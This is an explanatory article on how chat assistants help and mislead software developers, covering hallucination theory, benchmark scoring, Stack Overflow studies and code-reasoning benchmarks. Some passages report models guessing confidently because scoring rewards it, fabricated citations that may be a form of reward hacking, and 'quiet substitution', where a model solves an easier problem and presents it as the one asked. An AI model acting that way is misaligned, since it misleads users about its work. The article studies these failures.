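# Chat assistants in professional software engineering: where they help, where they mislead, and how far to trust them

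## What chat assistants are and how their answers go wrong

A chat assistant is a program that answers questions typed in ordinary language and takes the earlier conversation into account. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Software developers use them in a browser or in their code editor to look up how a library works, find bugs, review changes and think through hard problems. A wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, so anyone who relies on these programs needs some idea of what causes wrong answers.

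### From predicted words to coding agents

Every chat assistant runs on a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is often a fragment of a word. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It produces a page of code by repeating these steps.

AI companies build the language model behind a chat assistant in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on an enormous collection of text, including source code. In post-training, they use example dialogues, people's ratings of answers and automatically scored tasks to adjust the model until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. The chat assistant is the adjusted model plus software that stores the transcript, adds the company's standing instructions and sends both to the model with each new question.

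That bundle of text is the model's context. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training. Training is enough to answer a question about sorting a list in Python. But if a developer asks why the function `load_orders` returns duplicates without pasting any code, the model can only describe what usually goes wrong in functions with names like that. The answer changes if the developer pastes the function, and may change again if they add the definition of the database table. Some assistants add some of this material automatically. In retrieval, the software searches documentation, code or issue reports for passages that match the question and puts them into the context before the model answers.

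In a coding agent, the model's output can include a request to open a file, edit it or run a command. The surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. If the agent's code imports a library that does not exist, the error message is added to the context and the model can use it in the next attempt. With a plain chat assistant, the developer has to discover the failure. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into four tiers by what they are allowed to do: explain code with read-only access, propose a patch, edit inside a sealed test environment, and take actions that affect shared code, passwords or live systems. Evidence that justifies using an agent at the lowest tier is not enough to justify using one at the highest.

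### Why false answers arise

Much of the recent debate concerns an argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They reworked it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In one example, from May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth, to be given only if known. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts.

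They begin with pretraining, and they assume training text that contains no falsehoods at all. Take any model fitted to that text and turn it into a judge: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and invalid otherwise. Then try the judge on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random plausible errors. The authors prove that

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − |V|/|E| − δ

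Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and ordinary pretraining keeps δ small too. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore generate false ones.

For facts that follow no pattern, the lower bound on the share of false answers is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. Software has both kinds of facts. Many tutorials show how to call Python's `print`, while a configuration switch in a little-used library may appear in only one changelog.

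Rarity does not explain every false answer, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Writers mention published papers repeatedly, yet inventing references has been a prominent failure of models. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models may well invent package names for the same reason. They also reproduce mistakes in their training text.

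Post-training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". According to the second half of the argument, models still guess so often because most benchmarks, the standard tests on which companies compare models, award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An answer with a one-in-ten chance of being right is then worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Companies tune and select models on such scores, which favour a model that always answers. SWE-bench, in which a model must resolve real issues from software projects, scores only whether the patch passes the tests, so a model gets no credit for admitting uncertainty. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that HumanEval, an older test of short Python functions, gives no credit for it either. Human raters, whose preferences feed into post-training, add to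 the pressure to guess because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

Accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of its answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks and stating the scoring rule in each question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%.

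*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects incentives as the explanation. It agrees that models go wrong where training text is sparse, but argues that no scoring rule can fix the problem because the transformer, the network design behind these models, only continues patterns and cannot detect when it has run out of facts. Its evidence is an external checker that blocked every false answer in its tests. This result supports using external checkers, but it is weak evidence against the role of incentives, because training experiments show that rewards do change how often a model abstains. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only right answers eliminated abstention and led to high rates of hallucination, while a fixed penalty for errors led to an "abstention trap". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a better balance,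 with moderate rewards for "I don't know" reducing wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A harder objection to having assistants decline when unsure is that they would also withhold many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones well enough to choose which questions to decline. They simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and whose confidence signal is about as good as published methods achieve. To cut its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They would rather have the assistant give the answer and mark it as doubtful, and few companies would sell an assistant that withheld so many correct answers.

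Nobody has yet shown that reward causes the guessing in models already released. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models, taken from before and after post-training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training, and rose further in the post-trained models when they were asked for sources. These results fit the incentive account, but they also fit plain instruction-following, since a model trained to do as the user asks will supply references on request. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changes the reward during training. The review *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) calls for randomized tests of this sort.

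### Four kinds of wrong answer

An assistant can fail a developer without inventing anything. Suppose a log file contains lines such as `2026-07-01 09:30 Europe/Paris`, and a developer asks, "How do I get the times in this log into UTC with Python?" The following code does it:

```python
from datetime import datetime, timezone
from zoneinfo import ZoneInfo

text, zone = line.rsplit(" ", 1)
local = datetime.strptime(text, "%Y-%m-%d %H:%M").replace(tzinfo=ZoneInfo(zone))
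utc = local.astimezone(timezone.utc)
```

The result is 07:30, because Paris is two hours ahead of UTC in July.

Now suppose the assistant offers `datetime.parse_zoned(line).to_utc()`. This code is shorter and easier to read, but Python has neither method. This is a hallucination, an answer that names something that does not exist or asserts something that cannot be true.

Or suppose the assistant gives the correct code except that it swaps the day and month in the format, writing `"%Y-%d-%m %H:%M"`. The program then reads 1 July as 7 January, and it crashes only when the log reaches the 13th of a month. This is a code error, an ordinary bug in code that uses real libraries and attempts a solvable task.

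*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) distinguishes errors from hallucinations by whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it rests on. Swapping two letters repairs the format string, but the developer has to remove the call to `parse_zoned` and build on something else. Some cases are harder to classify, especially those where the code misuses a real function. The paper counts such misuse as an error if the function could meet the request on some reading, and as a hallucination if the answer credits the function with behaviour it lacks. For instance, Python's `datetime.fromisoformat` exists but does not accept names like `Europe/Paris`, so an answer asserting that it does would be a hallucination.

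An answer can mislead by leaving something out, even if everything in it is true. Suppose the assistant returns correct code for reading Paris timestamps from a log but doesn't mention clock changes. On 25 October 2026 the clocks in Paris went back an hour, so 02:30 came twice that night, and nothing in the log line shows which of the two it records. Python assumes the earlier one unless the code specifies otherwise. A developer reconstructing the order of events during an outage would need to know this, and testing the code on a July date wouldn't reveal the problem.

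The remaining kind of error is the misread request. "Get the times in this log into UTC" could be taken to include future entries, and an assistant could reply with `logging.Formatter.converter = time.gmtime`, which makes Python's logging module write UTC from now on. The line works but leaves the existing file unchanged. Kalai and colleagues put such cases outside their theory because identifying the mistake requires knowing what the developer meant, not just the question and answer. A worse, related error is quiet substitution, where the model drops a stated constraint or solves an easier problem and presents the result as what the developer asked for. Dasu and colleagues class that as a hallucination.

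### Why there is no single error rate

Chat assistants have no general error rate, because how often they are wrong depends on the request, the model and what counts as an error. Across 17 open models released between 2023 and 2026, Dasu and colleagues found hallucinations in 54% of responses to requests built to be impossible and in 5% of responses to closely matched solvable ones. On the impossible requests, the best model hallucinated 23% of the time and the worst 90%, and the rate was 21 percentage points higher when requests were framed as routine documentation work than when they were framed as a casual question or a learner's question. The study also counted a response as a hallucination if it warned that the task was impossible but then wrote the code anyway. Developers asking everyday questions are therefore unlikely to see a hallucination rate of 54%.

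Researchers also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues count any plausible falsehood, which includes much more than invented functions. An earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a "fact" as whatever belongs to the body of documents under study. Under that definition, as *Innovation* (2026) observes, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and most reported a single rate that combined mistakes that disappear when someone rephrases the question with mistakes that persist through every rephrasing.

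When a model can decline to answer, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Kalai and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, first normally and then having it generate two answers and abstain unless they agreed. Right answers fell from 71% of all questions to 61%, and wrong answers, judging from the published scores, fell from about 28% to about 9%. Abstaining therefore lowered accuracy but raised what Yona and colleagues call attempted accuracy, the share correct among questions the model did answer, from roughly 72% to 87%.

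Tools and supplied text change the error rates but do not bring them to zero. When a search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess, and Naboulsi quotes error rates of 17 to 33% for commercial legal research tools that search a case database before answering. Lin and colleagues list seven things that define any test result: the task, the context, the model, the tools, the checks applied to the output, the budget for retries and the amount of human help. Two scores are directly comparable only if the researchers have controlled or analysed the differences in all seven. On SWE-bench, the best baseline in the original study resolved 1.96% of issues, and a later agent resolved 78.4%. Models improved greatly, but the tools, benchmark variants and checking procedures changed too. The 78.4% score does not measure how well a chat assistant does when a developer pastes in an issue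 without the repository or any tests to run.

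## Asking general programming questions

A general programming question is one that someone could answer without seeing the asker's code. Examples are what `yield` does in Python, how to undo the last Git commit, and what the error `EADDRINUSE` means (another program is already using that network port). Programmers have published answers to most such questions many times, so a chat assistant's training data usually contains the right answer in several wordings. The remaining errors are mostly on questions whose answers are rare or have changed.

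### The Stack Overflow ban

Before chat assistants, developers took many of these questions to Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. On 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow (2022) banned posts written with it, even those that would otherwise have been acceptable. Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quoted the moderators' reason: "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low".

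Users had posted thousands of ChatGPT answers, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, and spotting a bad one often took a careful read by someone who knew the subject. The site's volunteer reviewers could not keep up. The moderators called the ban temporary, but it was still in place in July 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026). The company had introduced its own assistant in December 2025 (Stack Overflow, 2025), which searches the site's existing answers and then passes the best matches to a language model.

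### What ChatGPT got wrong in 2023

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues at Purdue University counted the errors in ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions. They used the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They chose similar numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, including popular and obscure ones, both old and new. They pasted each question into a fresh chat and kept the first answer. Two of the researchers then checked each answer sentence by sentence against the accepted Stack Overflow answer, official documentation and other sources.

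They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Under their grading rule, one wrong statement made the whole answer incorrect, so the figure includes answers whose code worked but which misused a term. They also judged 35% of the answers incomplete and 77% verbose, meaning they contained repeated, irrelevant or unnecessary material.

The most common fault was misunderstanding the question, which affected 54% of the incorrect answers. One person asked how `public`, `private` and `protected` differ in Java, and ChatGPT replied with long definitions of encapsulation and inheritance. Factual errors, such as invented links or a claim that some function solves a problem when it doesn't, affected 36%. Code errors affected 28% and wrong terminology 12%, and some answers had several faults. Faulty code generally looked correct, since only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, while 48%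 were wrong logic and 39% were wrong use of a library or function.

ChatGPT did better on questions where its training text was likely to be richer. It gave incorrect information on 45% of the most-viewed questions, 54% of those with average views and 58% of the least-viewed. The figure was 47% for questions posted before ChatGPT's release and 58% for later ones. Kalai and colleagues' argument about rare facts would predict this pattern. The type of question (conceptual, how-to or debugging) made no significant difference.

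Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones without being told which was which. The participants could search the web and run code, but could not look the question up on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They overlooked misinformation in the incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of them blamed the logical, thorough-looking explanations. (ITPro's *ChatGPT gives wrong answers to programming questions* gives the preference as 39%, a figure from the preprint.)

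These percentages come from 56 comparisons, and the researchers had included wrong ChatGPT answers for five of the eight questions, so the percentages don't predict how often a working developer would be fooled. But the participants could check the answers and still missed many errors.

### Similar to the accepted answer, but wrong

The Purdue team spent about 216 hours grading answers by hand. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2025) tried a quicker measure in *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions*. They gave GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-7b, a small open model from Meta, 768 questions, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. Software scored how closely each answer resembled the accepted Stack Overflow answer, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.642 and LLaMA 0.617. Neither model's scores differed significantly between older and newer questions.

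Neither number is an accuracy rate, because a wrong answer can score high and a correct one can score low. Asked how to list the keys with null values in a Java map, LLaMA wrote code that returned the values instead of the keys, yet it scored 0.89. ChatGPT correctly answered another question by saying that Power BI could not export a fillable PDF, then suggested some alternatives, and scored 0.10. The accepted answer is also an imperfect standard. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) reports a test in which people who saw only the text of two competing answers agreed with the site's choice 66% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

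Questions about frameworks and libraries made up about 40% of those on which ChatGPT's answers were least similar to the accepted ones, but only 24% of those on which they were most similar. Among these library questions, 79% of those with low-similarity answers offered code as their only supporting material, against about 60% of those with high-similarity answers; the rest included extra material such as an error message or the expected output. This is only a correlation, but pasting the full error message takes little effort. Questions with low-similarity answers also relied more often on links, which these models could not open, so with an assistant that has no web access it is better to paste the linked passage.

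### How far the error rate has fallen

Nobody appears to have repeated the Purdue test on 2026 models with the same grading rule. Kabir and colleagues tried GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. Even if GPT-4 also correctly answered every question that GPT-3.5 had got right, its error rate on the full set would be around 37%, though 21 questions are too few for a firm estimate.

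A year later the reported scores were far higher. *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) used a language model to grade models' answers to Stack Overflow questions as acceptable or not, and the best model reached 95.5% on older questions. The remaining 4.5% is not comparable with the Purdue 52%, because an acceptable answer may still contain a wrong sentence and the grading procedure judged acceptability correctly only 84.4% of the time. Da Silva and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about such graders. One of the researchers read a sample by hand and found that about 44% of answers had little in common with the accepted one, compared with 22% when ChatGPT did the grading and 7% when LLaMA did.

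Models also did worse on recent questions in StackEval, probably in part because the answers were not in their training data. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions about open-source projects and attributed much of their success to earlier exposure to the same questions and answers. The questions may also have become harder. Da Silva and colleagues counted 674,425 new questions in the five months before ChatGPT's release and 296,718 in a similar period a year after it. Presumably, some of the people who still post have already tried an assistant without success.

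The strongest models now make almost no errors on standard algorithms. *PerfArena* (November 2026) tested 13 models on 99 problems from the practice site LeetCode, each in seven programming languages. GPT-6 Astra's solutions passed every time on easy and medium problems and 99% of the time on hard ones. Claude Opus 5.5 did nearly as well, and 11 of the 13 models had pass rates of at least 90% at every difficulty level. However, these exercises are completely specified, which is rarely true of the questions people ask.

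Recall of isolated facts has improved less. On *CodeSimpleQA* (2025), a set of short factual questions about programming and computing, GPT-5 averaged 62.9 and GPT-4o 46.7. Models newer than GPT-3.5 can still be verbose, too. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) found that when Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash were asked for a tail-recursive OCaml program, they often also supplied a version that was not tail-recursive and a long explanation of why tail recursion matters.

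The 52% figure comes from judging a 2023 model by a strict rule. A developer using a leading model today should expect much better answers to common questions, though there is no equally careful figure for current models.

### Answers that have gone out of date

An answer can be correct for one version of a library and wrong for the next. Suppose a developer asks, "How do I make a histogram in SciPy?", wanting to count a list of numbers into ten bins. An assistant may offer this:

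```python
import scipy
counts, edges = scipy.histogram(values, bins=10)
```

The code used to work because SciPy, a library for scientific computing, also offered many of the NumPy library's functions under its own name. SciPy's maintainers have since removed this function, so the call now fails. The current equivalent is `numpy.histogram(values, bins=10)`.

Old tutorials and human experts both keep the dated form in circulation. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that 58.4% of the site's obsolete answers were probably already obsolete when posted, and that people updated only 20.5% after a reader pointed out the problem. Chat assistants are trained on this kind of text along with the current documentation.

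A better question would be:

> I have Python 3.12, NumPy 2.2 and SciPy 1.15 on Linux. I want to count a list of numbers into ten equal-width bins. Which function should I use in these versions?

Stating the goal probably helps most here, because it lets the assistant consider options outside SciPy. The platform doesn't matter for this question, but it does for many questions about command-line tools. For example, `sed -i 's/a/b/' file` edits a file on Linux but fails on a Mac, where `-i` needs an extra argument.

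Stating the library version helps less than one might expect. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on functions from 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one task, where the model had to fill in a missing function call, adding a description of what the function does, without its name, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library version as well brought no measurable gain. Part of the gain from the description must come from the model no longer having to guess what the programmer wanted next, and stating the goal in a question has the same effect.

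GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.1 on those that had changed, and for most models the gap was widest in the newest releases. When the models chose the wrong function, they tended to use a familiar one that exists in most versions, so the code may run without an obvious error. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their scores, but the gap still widened. Cipollone and colleagues did not test assistants that can search. The version number may be more useful to those assistants, because they can use it to find the right documentation page.

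Without search, the developer can paste that page into the question. This helps, but the code may still fail. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 older or smaller models, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, by giving them notes on 270 library changes that came after most of the models' training. With only a short note, about 75% of answers made any use of the change, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, 66% ran. Prompts that made the model reason first or check its code against the documentation afterwards added about 11 points. Current models should do better, but asking for that check is still worthwhile when a library has just changed.

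### Which questions need only a light check

A light check means running the code on a small input or finding the function or option in the official documentation. That is enough for the basic rules of a widely used language, standard algorithms, everyday use of common tools and familiar error messages. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) gives a rough indication of where a light check stops being enough. It measured how predictable the wording of Stack Overflow questions was for Pythia 6.9B, a small open model. Questions about sorting, configuring the Nginx web server and basic Python array errors were among the most predictable. A question about resuming an interrupted job in LangGraph, a newer tool, with several server processes running was among the least predictable. Pythia is far weaker than any current assistant, and the study didn't grade its answers, but the Purdue results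 show a similar divide.

The choice of model matters even for textbook problems. GPT-5.4-mini passed only 73% of the time on *PerfArena*'s hard problems. On the benchmark's three number theory problems, it passed 24% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-6 Astra. Explanations of theory need more care than code because the reader can't run them. In the OCaml course, most of the nine models struggled with theory questions, and the middle group averaged a B.

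A light check is not enough for questions about new releases, rare tools or version-dependent behaviour. The developer should also read the documentation or release notes for the installed version and test the exact behaviour in doubt. For instance, `numpy.uint8(100) + 200` gives 300 in NumPy 1, but 44 and a warning in NumPy 2, because the result now has to fit into eight bits. An assistant that answers "300" is giving the result that was correct for years, and a developer who tests it in NumPy 1 will also get 300.

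## Asking how code in your own project behaves

The answer to a question about one project depends on that project's code, whereas a general programming question has the same answer for everyone who uses the same versions. If a developer asks, "Can `user` be null on line 40?", the answer depends on which functions call the function containing that line, what they pass in, and whether earlier code has already rejected null. Much of that code is usually in other files. If the project is private, those files were probably not in the model's training data, and if it is open source, the training data may have contained an older version. The assistant therefore needs access to the relevant code, even if an assistant wrote it in an earlier chat.

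### Fifteen questions from code reviews

*RubberDuckBench* (Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 15 questions about how a project's code behaves, five each for Java, Python and C++. The questions began as review comments on pull requests (proposed code changes that other developers review) in 13 open-source projects. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.1 to help pick out comments that called for reasoning about the code and rewrite them as self-contained questions. Some are about what a function in the project does or what value a variable can hold. Others are about how a library call behaves at that point in the code, or about its speed.

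For each question, the researchers wrote small programs to establish the right answer, then wrote a marking scheme, which took about 12 person-hours. An answer starts with full marks and loses points for omissions and more for false statements. Three of the researchers graded every response by hand and agreed almost perfectly. They also tried grading with a language model, but its marks were sometimes off by more than 20%.

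The average score was 60.2%. Grok 4 scored highest at 69.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4 at 68.5% and GPT-5 at 67.8%. Every model answered each question three times. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 earned full marks on all three attempts for two of the 15 questions, and no other model did so for more than one. Models scored higher on questions about library behaviour (63.7%) than on questions about the project's own functions (55.0%).

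On average, the models hallucinated on 58.3% of the questions. Mohammed and colleagues count any incorrect or made-up information as a hallucination, so the figure includes misreadings of the code as well as invented functions. Grok 4 made false statements on six questions and OpenAI's o3 on ten.

The models lost more points to omissions than to false statements, even though the marking scheme penalizes false statements more heavily. Qwen 3 Coder lost more to false statements than any other model did, but they accounted for only 17.8 of the roughly 50 percentage points it lost. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 made false statements on only seven questions each, but scored about 55% because they left out so much.

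Bryn Mawr College's *A Benchmark for AI Coding Assistants* has 15 questions, each worth nearly seven points of the total, so small differences between models mean little. Grok 4's lead was statistically significant only over the seven lowest-ranked models. Price did not predict quality. Grok 4 cost 5 cents per query, while Claude Opus 4, which ranked lower, cost about 60 cents. All of these models are now more than a year old.

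The prompts asked the model to act as a developer and reason step by step, but the paper doesn't specify how much of each project's code they contained. Some of the wrong answers may therefore reflect missing code rather than poor reasoning.

### What a full answer contains

One of the questions concerns this method from Mantid, a program for analysing neutron-scattering data:

```cpp
std::string QtReflEventView::getTimeSlicingType() const {
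  return m_sliceTypeStrMap.at(m_sliceType);
}
```

`m_sliceTypeStrMap` is a `std::map`, C++'s standard lookup table. The question was whether `.at(m_sliceType)` differs from `[m_sliceType]`. If a key is missing, `at()` throws an exception, while `[]` adds the key to the map with a default value. That difference doesn't matter in this program, because the map has an entry for every value that `m_sliceType` can take. But the method is declared `const` on the first line, which means it can't change the object, so the compiler rejects `[]` because it might add an entry.

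The marking scheme has seven points:

| What the answer should cover | Points | Deduction for an omission | Deduction for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the two forms differ | 2 | 1 | 2 for denying any difference |
| What each form does with a missing key, and that no key can be missing here | 3 | 1 for each part | 2 for treating a missing key as a real possibility |
| That the method is `const`, and that this rules out `[]` | 2 | 1 for each part | none listed |

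An answer that warns about missing keys loses two points because the warning is false for this program, though it would be good advice in a C++ textbook. A developer who believed it might write error handling for a case that can't occur. An answer that doesn't mention missing keys loses fewer points, and the developer can still ask about them.

The scheme is strict. A developer who only wants to know whether the two forms are interchangeable would be happy with "No, `[]` won't compile because the method is `const`," but that answer earns five of the table's seven points, or 71%, which is above Grok 4's average. A score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that 31% of the answers were useless.

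### What changes when the assistant can read the code

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) put the same 15 questions to newer models and varied how much code the models could see. In one condition, the model received only the function in question, about 20 to 50 lines. In the other, it could open any file in the repository, the project's full collection of code, but could not run the project. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.2% with the function alone and 78.3% with the repository, a gain equal to about a third of one question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 78.7% to about 84%. Language models graded the answers, so these scores are not comparable with the original ones.

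Access to the repository made far more difference in a larger test, *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which has 260 questions about 26 lesser-known Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.34 out of 10 for correctness without the code and 7.34 when it could search the repository. *SWE-QA-Pro* excludes questions that strong models, including Sonnet 4.5, could answer without the code, so the gain would be smaller on an ordinary mix of questions. A weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, only went from 2.34 to 2.84.

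The clarity scores hardly changed. GPT-4.1 scored 9.23 for clarity without the code and 9.13 with it, while its correctness score doubled from 3.42 to 6.86. A developer therefore can't tell from how clearly an answer is written whether the assistant has seen the relevant files.

Assistants that can search the code still make mistakes, though they rarely invent things. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) put 500 questions from the discussion pages of 50 open-source projects to 20 models running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5.2 earned the largest share of the available points (62.7%), and Claude Opus 4.6 gave fully correct answers most often (27.5% of the time). The researchers had a language model sort the low-scoring answers of three leading models by their main fault. On average, in 33% of these answers the model found the right code but misread it, in 28% it was vague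 or incomplete, in 19% it missed relevant files, and in 16% it proposed edits when the user needed an explanation. Only 4% referred to something that didn't exist.

The newest models are clearly better. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 124 questions that professional engineers wrote about large projects, and lets the agents run the software as well as read its code. An answer passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist of about ten. In May 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex, passed 40.8% of the time. By October, Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* leaderboard showed Claude Opus 5 at 63.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 60.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 59.1%, with margins of error of about five points.

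One of these questions is why SimpleLogin, an email-alias service, sometimes delivers replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four test replies and recorded where each one went. This showed the cause, but the answer failed because GPT-5.4 never tried an address that matched no contact. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and never reproduced the fault. Lack of evidence from running the program accounted for 46% of the checklist items that Claude models failed. If the agent can run code, it is worth asking for a test and its output, and listing the cases it should try.

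Results also vary between attempts. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas is Complete* reports that models were two to three times as likely to succeed on one of three attempts as on all three across the whole SWE Atlas suite, which also covers writing tests and restructuring code.

### What to supply and how to ask

What to paste depends on the question:

- For a question about a value, include the function, the places that call it and every line that sets the value.
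- For a question about a function call, include the function's definition, or the name and installed version of the library it comes from.
- For a question about a setting, include the configuration file, the code that reads it and the command that starts the program.

Answers about settings need particular care. Lyu and colleagues found that models consistently struggled with command-line arguments, packaging and dependency injection (where a framework gives each component the objects it needs). In these areas, the value that determines the code's behavior often passes through several files before the program uses it.

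A coding agent can find the relevant files itself, but a developer who knows where to look should probably still name them. *RepoNav* (2026) gave agents a more structured way to navigate a repository, which made their answers more correct and complete. The gains were largest on "why" questions that needed evidence from several files. Lyu and colleagues found that questions about design reasons were hard and questions about where something is in the code were easy. But *SWE-QA* (2025) found that "what" and "where" questions were the hardest, so a question's form doesn't reliably predict its difficulty.

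The assistant also needs the reason for the question. In one RepoProbe case, a user asked whether a project could add a setting for where it saves its logs. The user wanted this because the program was crashing on Windows, which doesn't let ordinary users create symbolic links (files that point to other files). GPT-5.2 wrote a long plan for adding the setting, but the program would still have crashed because it would have tried to create the same kind of link in the new folder. The maintainer's solution was to copy the file instead. A better question would have been, "Logging fails with WinError 1314. What causes this, and would a different log folder help?"

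For the Mantid example, a good request might be:

> Can I replace `m_sliceTypeStrMap.at(m_sliceType)` with `m_sliceTypeStrMap[m_sliceType]` in the method below? I have included the header that declares both variables, the code that fills the map and every line that sets `m_sliceType`. For each claim about this program, give the file and line that support it. If a claim depends on code you haven't seen, tell me which code.

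Some evidence suggests that asking for supporting lines helps. Ugare and Chandra tested a more demanding template, in which the model had to list every function it examined with its file and line, trace how the important variables change, and look for evidence for the opposite answer. On the RubberDuckBench questions, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0% but made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a larger related test, Opus had to work out whether the two code changes in each of 170 pairs would give the same test results. A similar template raised its accuracy from 78% to 89%, but Opus took nearly three times as many steps.

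### Answers that are true in general but false here

In one of those comparisons, both changes were meant to fix how Django, a Python web framework, displays years before 1000. One of them called `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. Python's built-in `format` would turn 476 into "0476", so with an ordinary prompt the model judged the two changes equivalent. But the same file defines its own `format` function, which takes a date and crashes when given a number. The template led the model to look up that definition, and it then answered correctly.

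Ugare and Chandra found that models often guess what a function does from its name. Developers can catch the resulting mistakes by opening the definition of any function the answer depends on, even one with a familiar name.

Another warning sign is a sentence that would be just as true of any other project. One answer to the Mantid question, produced with an ordinary prompt, included the claim that `at()` "provides proper error handling if an invalid SliceType is somehow passed". Nothing in that claim comes from Mantid's code. A useful follow-up is, "Which line could pass an invalid value?" Answering it requires checking how the program fills the map and sets the variable. By making those checks, the model using the template found that no key could be missing.

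An assistant can describe every line of code it cites accurately and still miss the line that determines the answer. One RubberDuckBench question is whether code in ClusterFuzz, Google's bug-finding tool, needs its check for an empty build directory. Using the template, the model traced five functions, found a real way for the directory to be empty, and confidently gave the wrong answer, that the check was needed. The check is unnecessary because the next object the program creates, a `Runner`, already stops with an error if the directory is empty. When an assistant answers that a check is needed, the developer should also ask what would happen without it and have the assistant follow the value through the code that runs next.

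## Using the packages and functions an assistant names

Code from an assistant usually depends on packages, functions, parameters and versions that other people created, and the assistant can hallucinate any of them. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was setting up error logging in JavaScript. It loaded the real package `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node` and also `@opentelemetry/auto`, which doesn't exist.

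Invented functions and parameters tend to fail quickly in Python. For example, `json.dumps(data, sort=True)` raises an error because the real parameter is `sort_keys`. JavaScript functions often take their settings as an object and ignore any they don't recognize, so an invented option can go unnoticed. An invented version number usually does no harm, because the installer can't find it. An invented package name is more dangerous, because someone may have published a package under that name.

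### Why an invented package name is a security risk

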